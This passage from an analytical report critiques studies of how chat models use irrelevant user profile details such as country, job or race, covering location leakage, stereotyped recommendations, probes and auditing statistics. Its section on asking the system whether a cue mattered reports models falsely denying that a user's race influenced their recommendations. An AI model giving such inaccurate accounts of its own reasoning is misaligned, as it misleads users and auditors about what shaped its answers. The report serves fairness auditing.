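| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% (5,363 answers) |

The story openings gave similar results. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.5% to 21.3% with the country in both places, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 8.8%.

Where the country appears in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked four times as often when the country was in the profile block as when it was in the system prompt, possibly because a block inside the user's message looks like something the user typed, which a cooperative reader would have more reason to use than a developer's note. But GPT-5-nano leaked slightly more when the country was in the system prompt. No placement is safest for every model, so an auditor has to test the one the product uses.

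The system prompt in the main experiments also ended with "Be concise and direct; avoid being generic". A local reference is an easy way to avoid being generic, so this line may have raised the rates. The appendix gives versions of the prompt without this line, so its effect is unclear.

### What the baseline leaves out

The test counts only mentions of the country assigned to that run, so a baseline of 0.04% does not mean that the models hardly ever mention a country unprompted. If a model named the United States in every answer, this would count as a leak only in the runs assigned to the United States, or one run in 193. Llama's baseline was eight leaks in 19,300 answers, which is about what one would expect if 8% of its answers named some country (0.08 × 19,300 / 193 = 8).

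The requests themselves probably prompt some of those mentions. One example that Jiang and colleagues print is "Write 3 to 4 lines about India", and any sensible answer to it will count as a leak when the assigned country is India.

The baseline is still the right comparison for measuring the profile's effect, but answers without a profile may also contain local detail. When Col and Chan asked Gemini 3 Flash for the plot of an action film with Australia in the profile, it produced a chase through Sydney's business district. A film has to be set somewhere, and without the profile the model might have chosen Los Angeles, which is no more neutral.

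The small number of baseline leaks also makes the paper's headline figure unstable. Col and Chan report that Llama's leakage rose to 793 times its baseline, which is 31.72% divided by the rounded 0.04%. The raw counts give 6,121 / 8 = 765. Another run could easily produce five or twelve baseline leaks instead of eight, which would change the multiple to about 1,200 or 500. The rise of 31.7 percentage points would hardly change.

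### When the location reads "Unknown"

Some of the effect might come from having a profile at all, whatever it contains. To test this, Col and Chan kept the location line but replaced the country with the word "Unknown". They then split the leakage rate into an effect of format and an effect of content:

λc = λ₀ × format factor × content factor

The format factor is the rate with "Unknown" divided by the baseline, and the content factor is the rate with a real country divided by the rate with "Unknown". The results for Llama 3.1-8B were:

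| Placement | No location | "Unknown" | Real country | Format factor | Content factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile block | 0.04% | 0.48% | 22.29% | 12 | 46 |
| System prompt | 0.04% | 2.23% | 21.63% | 56 | 9.7 |
| Both | 0.04% | 2.86% | 31.72% | 72 | 11 |

The profile-block row has two problems. Its content factor is about 46 (22.29 / 0.48), although Col and Chan give a range of 8 to 11 for all three placements. They also report 1,714 leaks for a real country in the block, which at a rate of 22.29% implies about 7,690 answers, not the stated 19,300. With 19,300 answers, the rate would be 8.9% and the content factor about 18, still outside the range. The cause may be an unfinished run or a misprint. Until this is resolved, Llama's 22.3% in the main table is also doubtful.

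The format factor is also less reliable than it appears. In the "Unknown" condition, an answer counts as a leak if it contains the word "unknown", whereas the baseline counts country names. A story about an explorer could include "unknown" without any influence from the profile. A fair baseline would be how often the word appears in answers to the same requests with no profile.

Some outputs treat the placeholder as a place, as in "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals". Col and Chan conclude that the structure of the prompt takes priority over its meaning, but the wording offers a simpler explanation for part of this. "Location: Unknown" reads like an empty field, while "a helpful assistant for a user in Unknown" reads as if Unknown were a place. That would fit the higher rate with the system prompt (2.23%) than with the block (0.48%).

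Multiplying the factors also makes the format seem more important than it is. With the country in both places, the format factor is 72 and the content factor is 11, but the format adds only 2.8 percentage points, while the country adds 28.9, about nine tenths of the total rise. Most of the leakage therefore needs a real country, and for that part one can still argue that a cooperative reader would try to use the location line, though this can't explain the holiday tips for Unknown locals.

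### Regions, education and retraining

To compare regions, Col and Chan divided each region's average leakage rate by the average for all 193 countries. Averaged over the three placements, Oceania had the highest ratio in every model, and Asia had the lowest or second lowest. The gaps were widest in Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the system prompt, where Oceania's ratio was 1.62 and Asia's was 0.75. That model's overall rate was 3.8%, so leaks occurred in about 6.2% of answers for Oceania and 2.9% for Asia. Col and Chan also describe North America as disproportionately affected, but in Llama its ratio for the short requests was below 1 with every placement.

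The search rule may account for some of these differences. If it matches country names inside longer words, "Samoan" counts as a leak for Samoa and "Australian" for Australia, but "French" doesn't count for France or "Thai" for Thailand. Single words from longer names also count, so a story about tropical islands could count as a leak for the Solomon Islands, and a fairy tale about a kingdom for the United Kingdom. The low baseline for the short requests suggests that these false matches are rare there, but they might be more common in the stories, whose baselines ranged from 0.2% to 0.8%.

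Col and Chan also compared leakage with three economic and social statistics. Income per person and internet use had no detectable association with it. Leakage was slightly lower for countries where more people enrol in higher education (r = −0.17), but this accounts for only about 3% of the variation between countries, and testing three statistics roughly triples the chance of a fluke. Col and Chan suggest that the kind of writing a country contributes to the training data may matter more than how many of its people are online, but the experiment didn't test this.

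Col and Chan tried to train the leakage away by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They paired each request and its location-free answer with all 193 countries, so that the models would learn to ignore the location. The attempt failed, with Llama's leakage rate going from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%.

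The paper says Qwen resisted the training and became worse, but both changes are well within what chance would produce. Its conclusion that light retraining cannot remove the behaviour is also too strong, because it tested only one recipe on two small models, and that recipe may have been too weak or badly designed.

### Other facts in the profile

A user's profile may list a home country alongside details such as a job, an illness or a divorce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how 13 models use such details. Their profiles have ten fields: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference.

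The requests are factual questions to which the profile is irrelevant. For example, a user who lost money in cryptocurrency asks what a price-to-earnings ratio measures, and a vegetarian who cooks for meat-eaters asks about the reaction that browns food. The models received each question alone, with the profile, with memories of earlier chats, or with both. The memories were meant to prompt unnecessary references, so they were close to the question's topic but didn't help answer it.

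Wang and colleagues group the failures by what the irrelevant detail does to the answer:

- Superficial attribute injection adds a personal remark to an otherwise ordinary answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained GDP (a country's total economic output), then told a retired police officer that it resembles the way crime statistics measure a city's safety.
- Advice inflation turns the explanation into guidance about the user's life. Asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with condolences for a dead grandparent, because the profile mentioned an inheritance, and went on to what the user should do with the money.
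- Unsolicited care provision adds help that nobody asked for. After explaining a balance sheet, Claude Haiku 4.5 brought up the user's new baby, money worries and lost sleep, and recommended counselling.

Most of these remarks repeat facts from the profile, so they are intrusive but not over-generalised. The answer to the police officer is closest to the surfing remark, because it assumes from their job title that they will like comparisons with crime.

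Another model, GPT-5.1, rated each answer from 1 (heavy use of irrelevant details) to 5 (none), and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators separately rated usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Input besides the question | Freedom from irrelevant details | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9 | 3.1 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Memories | 95.4 | 3.8 |
| Profile and memories | 54.0 | 3.6 |

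A score of 50.9 corresponds to an average rating of about 3. A mixture of 1s and 5s can give the same average as all 3s, so the score doesn't show that half the answers were free of irrelevant details.

Usefulness rose slightly when the models had a user profile, even though the answers contained more irrelevant details. An auditor therefore can't assume that every unrequested reference to a user's location or profile makes an answer worse. However, accuracy fell by up to 4.3% on standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge.

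The profile was included for every question, but a routing step decided each time whether to look up any memories, so the comparison between the two is uneven. This filter may explain the high score for memories, which makes them look almost harmless beside the profile. A later section discusses this kind of filtering as a remedy.

With the profile alone, scores ranged from 10.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 97.3 for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 40.1, although it leaked locations less often than Llama in Col and Chan's test. A model that rarely mentions a user's country unasked may still bring up the user's job or health, so an auditor should test each kind of detail separately.

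The model ranking is unreliable. In the paper's main results for profile and memories together, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. In a supplementary test with the same number of retrieved memories, they scored 20.0 and 51.0, which reverses their order. Six people agreed with the judge's ratings of irrelevant details about 90% of the time on average, but they checked only 34 answers. They also saw the judge's score and reasons first, which probably made them more likely to agree.

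These profiles may also contain more sensitive facts than a real product would store without being asked. OpenAI told Axios in 2024 that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health unless the user asks. But users may well ask it to remember such details. An OpenAI employee described getting a useful vaccine recommendation for a trip because ChatGPT had her health history.

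### Which requests are unrelated to place?

Jiang and colleagues chose requests that have many good answers, regardless of whether they involve geography, so an auditor who reuses the set should remove those that name a place. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) offers simple labelling rules for this. Under these rules, "Write a formal email to my boss in Korea" has a location and "Can you help me write an email?" does not. The language of a request doesn't count as a location, so a greeting in Spanish is not labelled as a reference to Spain.

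Removing place names isn't enough, because some questions depend on a place without naming one, such as "What number do I call for an ambulance?" *Location Not Found* (2026) tests models on questions of this kind. A model that ignored the user's country when answering them would be making a mistake.

A user's profile is often neither clearly relevant nor clearly irrelevant to a request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses three grades instead of a yes-or-no label, based on whether a user would almost never, possibly or inevitably think of a remembered fact when making the request. A liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may matter when ordering dinner, and being vegetarian always matters when ordering dinner. On this scale, the user's country is irrelevant to a metaphor about time, might help with the plot of a film,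 and is essential for finding a restaurant. An auditor could have several people grade each request before seeing any answers, then report the rate of unrequested references separately for each grade.

For facts other than location, the requests have to suit the profile. *OP-Bench* (2026) generates them from topics outside the user's stored preferences. Single requests will still miss some faults, because a user who might enjoy one mention of the surf coast probably won't enjoy the tenth. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether a system keeps returning to the same preference over a series of requests, and whether it brings up private details in the wrong setting.

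The auditor's own account can also spoil the test. Willison once asked ChatGPT to work out where a photo was taken, then realised it could have got the town from his earlier chats and had to start again. Tests of a consumer product need a fresh account for each profile.

### Scoring references that name no place

Searching for country names takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it misses many references to location. Two of the three sample outputs that Col and Chan print mention only a city (Bishkek and Sydney), and their rule would not count either unless the country's name appeared elsewhere in the answer. Adding cities, regions and words such as "French" to the search would catch such references.

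A search for place names would miss references to food, customs or landscape. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) includes instructions for removing country names from sentences, and one example changes "Gelato is a must-try in Italy" to "Gelato is a must-try dessert". The search would find only the original sentence, though the same line in a user's profile could prompt either one.

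An auditor can check whether a user's location influenced an answer beyond any explicit mention of it by comparing answers with and without the location in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's metaphor for a user in Kiribati was "Time is a tide in Kiribati". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models with no location in the prompt. About 80.5% compared time to a river and 2.5% to a tide. The location may therefore have influenced the choice of metaphor as well, in which case deleting "in Kiribati" would not remove all of its influence.

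One output can't prove this, and Qwen was not among the 15 models. An auditor would need to run the same request many times on the same model with Kiribati as the location, with a landlocked country and with no location, then count the mentions of tides. If tides came up as often for the landlocked country as for Kiribati, the profile's format would be a likelier cause than the island. The tests for semantic leakage used the same kind of matched comparison.

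Readers can help find differences that nobody thought to count. The auditor could mask every place name, show readers an answer and two possible countries, and ask which country was in the profile. Readers who are right much more than half the time must be picking up something that the name search missed.

Irrelevant information can also make an answer worse without appearing in it. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) examined recommendations for bedroom furniture when the model's input also contained an irrelevant signal about a summer candle. The model almost never recommended the candle, yet the appropriateness of its recommendations fell by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this to the signal drawing attention away from more useful products.

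An answer can refer to a user's location or profile without stereotyping anyone. Col and Chan don't report how many of the leaks contain a claim about people, so their 31.7% is not a rate of over-generalisation. An auditor should record separately whether an answer names the place, makes a claim about its people, or attributes a trait to the user.

### How many answers to collect

If n independent answers leak at a rate p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

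2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Col and Chan have 100 answers per country for each model and placement. At a rate of 16%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so most differences between individual countries on their maps could be noise. For Llama's rate of 31.7% across all 19,300 answers, the margin is only 0.7 points.

That second margin is too small, because the answers aren't independent. They come from just 100 requests, and some requests attract place names more than others. Suppose that whether one answer leaks has a correlation of 0.1 with whether another answer to the same request leaks. Each request has 193 answers, so the effective number is

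19,300 / (1 + 192 × 0.1) = about 955

and the margin grows to 3 points. Adding new requests would reduce it much faster than adding more answers to the old ones.

The number of answers needed also depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. If the answers are independent, and at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, about 90 answers per placement are enough to tell a rate of 3.8% from one of 16%. Telling 3.8% from 5% takes about 4,600 per placement.

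If a test of 300 independent answers finds no unrequested references to the user's location or profile, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of answers). In a product that handles a million such requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 answers with unrequested references daily.

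## Finding assumptions about background that change an answer

In a paired test, the auditor sends the same request twice with one cue about the user changed, compares the answers, and then asks the system whether the cue made a difference. The comparison can reveal assumptions that a search for place names would miss. For example, an exercise plan full of paddling drills may not mention a place, and the assumption behind it is visible only when the plan is compared with one the same system gives someone else.

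### Building the pairs

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used pairs of conversations that ended with the same request for five films. Each conversation had five exchanges on fixed topics. In one version, every message from the user contained a cue, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. In the other, neutral remarks replaced the cues. Neither version stated the user's race, gender or age. The team prepared 50 pairs for each of nine groups and ran them on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

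They scored each pair in two ways. One score measured how much the plots of the two sets of films differed. The other was GPT-4o's count of how many of the five films were associated with the group in question. An auditor needs both scores, because a list can change completely without becoming more stereotyped.

At least one score shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Cues that suggested a Black user or a child changed the films for all five models, while cues that suggested a White user changed them for none. Some of these changes may be welcome, since a user who asks about playground games may well be a child.

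Yan and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely word. Most products don't, so an auditor first has to measure how much the answers vary when the request stays the same. If two five-film lists share three films on average when the requests are identical, and two when the cues differ, the cue accounts for a difference of only one film.

Changing a cue also changes the words in the prompt, so semantic leakage could explain a difference. A film list might include more films about the sea because the word "surf" appeared in the conversation. A third version of the request, with "My cousin surfs" instead of "I surf", helps to separate this from an assumption about the user. If the list changes as much for the cousin as for the user, the word alone may explain the change, although models also confuse users with other people. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested how well models pick up preferences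 from long conversations. They were right about users' own preferences 42% of the time, but only 18% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences apart from the user's.

### Stated and implied race

Kantharuban and colleagues tested whether signs of a user's race change chatbots' advice on where to study and live. They used templates to generate 8,600 requests per task for each of seven chatbots, or about 120,000 in total. Some requests contained no sign of race. Others used dialect grammar, mentioned something that people associate with a racial group, or stated the user's race outright. The team also varied details such as test scores and budgets, to reduce the chance that race was a proxy for ability or wealth.

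For each answer, they looked up the share of people of the user's race at every recommended university or neighbourhood, and took the average:

mean share = (share at place 1 + share at place 2 + … + share at place n) / n

If a chatbot recommends three neighbourhoods to a Black user, and their residents are 10%, 20% and 60% Black, the mean Black share for that user is 30%. The shares come from official US statistics, so nobody has to decide whether a recommendation looks stereotyped.

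Stating a race changed the answers most. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistently significant effect. Dialect alone had little effect, often none that the team could detect. For White users, the answers hardly changed with any cue.

The wording of the answers changed too. All users gave the same transport requirements, but the answers stressed different ways of getting around depending on the dialect of the request: subways and buses for Black users, bike lanes for Hispanic users and cars for Asian users. When Black users stated their race, the university advice used the word "agricultural" unusually often. This may reflect a stereotype, but the word is also in the names of some historically Black universities, such as Florida Agricultural and Mechanical University, so an auditor who counts words should also read the sentences they come from.

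To choose the implied cues, the team prompted each model to list things it associated with each race, then pruned the lists by hand. The test therefore used cues the models already linked to race. It shows how such cues can affect an answer, but not how often real users give them.

A model can over-generalise when it tailors an answer to a user's background, even if the user invited it to. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A Black user may want a model to take race into account but not want to live in one of the few neighbourhoods it suggests to every Black user.

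### Asking the system whether the cue mattered

Kantharuban and colleagues followed each set of recommendations with a question about whether the user's race had influenced them. When the user had stated a race other than White, the replies almost always acknowledged the influence. When the user had only hinted at it, they did so at most 7.7% of the time. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users:

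| Model | Request with no sign of race | Reply denied the influence | Reply acknowledged the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

If all the denials were correct, the first two columns would match apart from chance. They differ, so some denials must be false, but it's impossible to tell which from the averages. The 15.9% for GPT-4o could come from a slight shift in every answer or a large shift in a few. Answers that came with a denial had shifted much less than those that came with an acknowledgement, so the denials were nearer the truth than the acknowledgements might suggest. For example, the average share of Black students at the universities GPT-4o mini recommended was 11.2% both in replies with a denial and when the request contained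 no sign of race.

The difficulty of the question may not fully explain the gap. A model has no record of how it arrived at an answer and can only produce a plausible account from the conversation, but chatbots also give wrong replies about much simpler facts. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had people ask their own chatbots whether they knew the user's name. Among ChatGPT users who had entered a name in their settings, 39% were told that ChatGPT didn't know it. Among those who hadn't supplied a name, 24% were told that it did know their name, and 15 of the 36 names it gave were wrong.

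A model's reply to "Did you assume that I surf?" is therefore poor evidence of whether it did. To find out, the auditor can delete the town from the profile and resend the request several times. The question is still worth asking, because users ask it too and a false denial is itself a fault.

### Guesses from questions that contain no cue

A model might also assume a background for a user who has given no sign of one. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked them to infer each writer's gender, race, income, education and type of home area. Grok-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini named an attribute nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they mostly chose male, White, high income, highly educated and urban.

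Panda and colleagues treat declining to guess as the only correct response and describe the guesses as unwarranted. But their prompt told the models to "decide on the best options" and listed exactly two for each attribute, neither of them "unknown". A person filling in such a form would probably guess as well. GPT-5's refusals are notable because it declined despite the instruction. The results show how readily a model follows an instruction to guess, but not that the other models make the same guesses when someone only asks how to improve their credit score.

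The lopsided guesses are also ambiguous, because always choosing the larger group gives the most correct answers when a prompt forces a choice. The explanations are more revealing, because models cited technical vocabulary as a sign of a man and linked care, empathy and household planning to women.

In a second version of the prompt, the team told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the question contained no clear clues. Most of the guesses disappeared, although some remained for education, and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept more of them than other models.

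Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that the guesses affect ordinary answers. They compared a model's answer to the plain question with its answers when the prompt gave the user's gender. For questions that GPT-4.1 mini had attributed to men, the plain answer was slightly closer in meaning to the answer written for a man (an average distance of 0.93, against 0.96 for a woman). For questions it had attributed to women, the plain answer was closer to the one written for a woman. The team interprets this as evidence of silent personalisation, but the topic of the question could also explain it. A question about caring for a relative could lead to both a guess of "female" and a warmly worded answer, without either causing the other. A paired test avoids this problem because only the cue changes.

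### Reading an assumption from inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to read off what the model represents, such as the user's gender. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible reading:

score for "female" = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + constant

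The probe's answer is the reading with the highest score. To train the probe, researchers give the model texts for which they know the right answer and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe gets them right.

If a probe's training examples of women were all conversations about knitting, it might learn to detect knitting rather than gender. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) avoided this by training their probes on short introductions that either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information about the user. The probes told these introductions apart perfectly from about the middle layers of each model onwards.

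The team used them on 14,000 constructed conversations with three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. After the introduction, the user asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character, such as where to buy beer or what else someone who often eats miso soup might try. The items were all neutral in some conversations and all fitted a stereotype of one group in others.

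When users said nothing about their race, the probe for Gemma classified them as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Direct questions such as "What is my race?" revealed almost nothing, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, after one conversation with stereotypically Asian items, Llama was asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

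Cues sometimes overrode what the user had stated. If a user said he was a man and then talked about clothing design and other hobbies associated with women, a model could treat him as a woman. The probe for Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of such conversations. The effect also appeared in Gemma's answers, where mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

Few real conversations contain six stereotyped items in a row. Probe readings also need a neutral comparison. In conversations with neutral items and no stated age, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". An auditor who saw only that reading might conclude that a stereotype had made the model treat the user as a child.

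### Does the internal signal affect the answer?

A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. The activity also contains information about the topic, so a probe that outputs "female" after a chat about clothing design may partly be detecting the topic.

For their film requests, Yan and colleagues also measured how much the internal activity differed between the two versions of each conversation, at the layers that most affected the answer. In the conditions where cues clearly changed the films, larger internal differences went with larger changes in the films, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Where the cues had no effect on the films, the correlation was weak or absent.

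They then removed the signal. If d is the direction of the average internal difference, scaled to length 1, the adjusted activity is

h′ = h − (h · d) d

which deletes the part of the activity that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. In the three models on which the team tried this, removing the signal could suppress the effect of a cue on the films, often by more than an instruction to ignore the user's demographics did. That is better evidence of a cause than a probe can give. But the direction contains everything that distinguishes a conversation with cues from a neutral one, including its subject matter. The result doesn't prove that the model had classified the user as Black or as a child.

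Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probes to correct the models as well as to read them. This is called steering. They multiplied the probe's weights for the desired reading by a factor N and added the result to the activity in some of the layers:

h′ = h + N × w

When a user stated one group and the conversation later suggested another, steering towards the stated group worked well. The stated group became the most likely completion of "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, age or class) in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. The answers also mentioned the stated group more often. If N was too large, the answers merely repeated the group's name.

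Mentioning the stated group more often isn't always an improvement. A man who gave his gender once at the start may not want to read about it in every answer, so steering could replace a wrong assumption with a mention of his gender that he didn't ask for.

When users had said nothing about their background, the team steered the model towards "no information". This generally failed, and answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Steering helped when the user had supplied the correct attribute, but not in the more common case where the model should stop guessing. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots don't normally have.

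### From constructed prompts to real conversations

The experiments described so far used prompts that researchers or models had written. OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the problem on real requests. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers under different user names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats.

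One example, from a public collection of chats, is a request for "5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. 95% of the answers were about engineering when the user's name was Anthony, compared with about half when it was Ashley.

Because answers vary at random, a single pair can look stereotyped by chance. The study therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones. If half of Ashley's answers and 5% of Anthony's are about education, a randomly drawn pair gives education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%. It gives the reverse with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%, so the net rate is 45%. If both names got education half the time, each probability would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

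In OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), GPT-4o judged which pairs of answers reflected a harmful stereotype. It found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of task with older models. Requests for stories had the highest rate. The study found no difference in the quality of the answers.

An average of 0.1% can hide large effects. If one request in 450 had a net rate of 45%, like the "ece" example, and the rest had zero, the average would be 0.1%. The figure also covers only stereotypes that GPT-4o judged harmful, so "You probably surf" would not count. These judgments are more reliable for gender than for race. GPT-4o agreed with people on the direction of a gender stereotype in 90% of cases, but in only 42% of the comparisons between Hispanic and White names. Swapping names also can't reveal the effects of how people write, because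 the message stays the same.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's writing as the cue to their background. They added the same questions to the end of 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots. The questions were about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer didn't depend on who was asking. In some of these fields, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and White users, or for women and men.

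That figure can make the effect sound larger than it was, because it counts statistically detectable differences, and with thousands of conversations even tiny differences are detectable. The average gap in recommended salary was never much more than $400. For the medical and legal fields, the researchers had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to change. Many of the conversations were about the users' values or controversial subjects, and some users may have stated their identity, so what people talked about could have affected the answers as well as how they wrote.

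### Asking people's own chatbots

In April and May 2025, Wang and colleagues had 800 Americans ask the same 13 questions from their own accounts, half with ChatGPT and half with Gemini. Each half had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The questions included requests for five films, haircuts, cuisines and credit cards. Because people used their own accounts, the answers could draw on whatever the product had stored about them, which an outside researcher can't reconstruct.

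The team measured how much the recommendations for two groups differed, then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large. After a correction for the number of comparisons, most differences by race or gender were not significant. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to women and men. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods, with slightly lower card fees and neighbourhood incomes for women.

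The team then used constructed prompts to ask the same models similar questions. When the prompt ended with "Keep in mind that I am" followed by a race, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of Black users and 6% of White users. When the prompt gave a gender instead, it recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no man. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, 200 of whom were Black, *Black Panther* appeared once.

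This is strong evidence that constructed prompts can give a badly exaggerated picture of ordinary use. It is weaker evidence that the products make no assumptions. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error for a film that about 20% of users get is

2 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.08

so a difference of less than about 8 percentage points between Black and White users could easily go unnoticed. The participants also pasted in prepared questions, which removed any cues in how they would have phrased the requests themselves.

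Comparing group averages can also miss mistakes about individuals. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, two of whom identified as queer men. Errors like this can affect people of every race and leave the averages for Black and White users the same. People who don't fit a stereotype may get more of these errors. In *PersonaMem-v2*, leading models were right about 49% of preferences that matched a stereotype of the user's group, 42% of neutral ones and 33% of those that went against a stereotype.

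The chatbots made more use of location. Participants described 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant recommendations and 81% of Gemini's as local, excluding answers that listed only chain restaurants. A product that shows little tailoring by race may therefore still use other information it has about a user.

### Small tests on newer models

The models in the field study were old by the end of 2026. Informal tests that year on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 give a first indication of how later models behave. In fiction, the models still relied on stereotypes, giving a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

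Another test compared two users who asked the same question about salary. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other worked double shifts and struggled to heat an apartment. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, a difference of about 2%. When asked afterwards to estimate each user's current income, it put the first at $800,000 to $1 million and the second at about $85,000, roughly a tenfold difference. Claude showed a similar pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to give an estimate.

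Style had more effect on book and holiday recommendations. Cheerful messages with emojis tended to get romance novels, while blunt ones tended to get science fiction and thrillers. Travel recommendations included more about safety and wellness when the style suggested a woman, and more about adventure, surfing and nightlife when it suggested a man.

These tests were small and exploratory, so the exact figures mean little. The model gave its income estimates only after the salary advice, so it may not have formed them earlier. The book recommendations may also have matched the mood of the message without the model inferring gender, since a lighter book suits a playful request. The pattern still suggests the hypothesis that a model can produce a stereotyped estimate of a user's background when asked for one but make little use of it in its advice.

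### Strength of the cue

Stating a race and asking the model to keep it in mind is close to an instruction, so *Black Panther* is a predictable if unimaginative result. Users who only give a name or use a particular turn of phrase have not asked the model to consider race.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race, with seven models and more than ten million answers. Very explicit cues produced stronger differences between groups than implicit ones. The choice of cue could also change which group appeared to be at a disadvantage. One of their examples is a health question that Gemma 3 27B answered with "yes" when the prompt gave no information about the user:

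| Source of the user's gender | Woman | Non-binary or unisex name | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user is" and a gender | No | Yes | No |
| "I am" and a gender | No | No | No |
| A name | No | No | Yes |
| An earlier conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An auditor who tested only names would report that men got different advice from everyone else, while one who used earlier conversations would report no difference. This is a single question, but it shows why a paired test should include several cues, including the kind the product receives.

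Some cues work less well in speech than in text. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that models with speech input could tailor answers to a gender stated in text, but made limited use of the same information in a voice. When Yan and colleagues combined cues for two attributes, such as race and age, the films changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects.

### Type of question

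The same cue can change a film list but barely affect medical advice. If a cue triples the odds of a particular answer, it raises the chance of recommending one of two equally likely films from 50% to 75%, but it raises a 1% chance of telling a user to ignore chest pain to only about 3%. A cue can more easily change the answer when a request has many good answers, which fits OpenAI's finding that stories had the highest rate of stereotypes. It also explains why Kearney and colleagues found so many differences in questions on which the models were uncertain.

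Developers may also have trained newer models to treat some subjects more carefully. In the informal tests, users' backgrounds had little effect on salary and medical advice, where using them would look like discrimination, and more effect on advice about books and travel, where it would seem like personalisation. The tests don't show whether this difference comes from such training or from the arithmetic above. In either case, an auditor who tests only high-stakes questions could miss most of the assumptions that users encounter.

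### Model generation

Among the models that OpenAI compared, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates of harmful stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues also found that post-training greatly reduced the bias, whereas earlier evidence suggested that it leaves most associations in place. Both can be true if post-training changes when an association affects an answer. The difference between fictional incomes and real budget advice suggests that it does.

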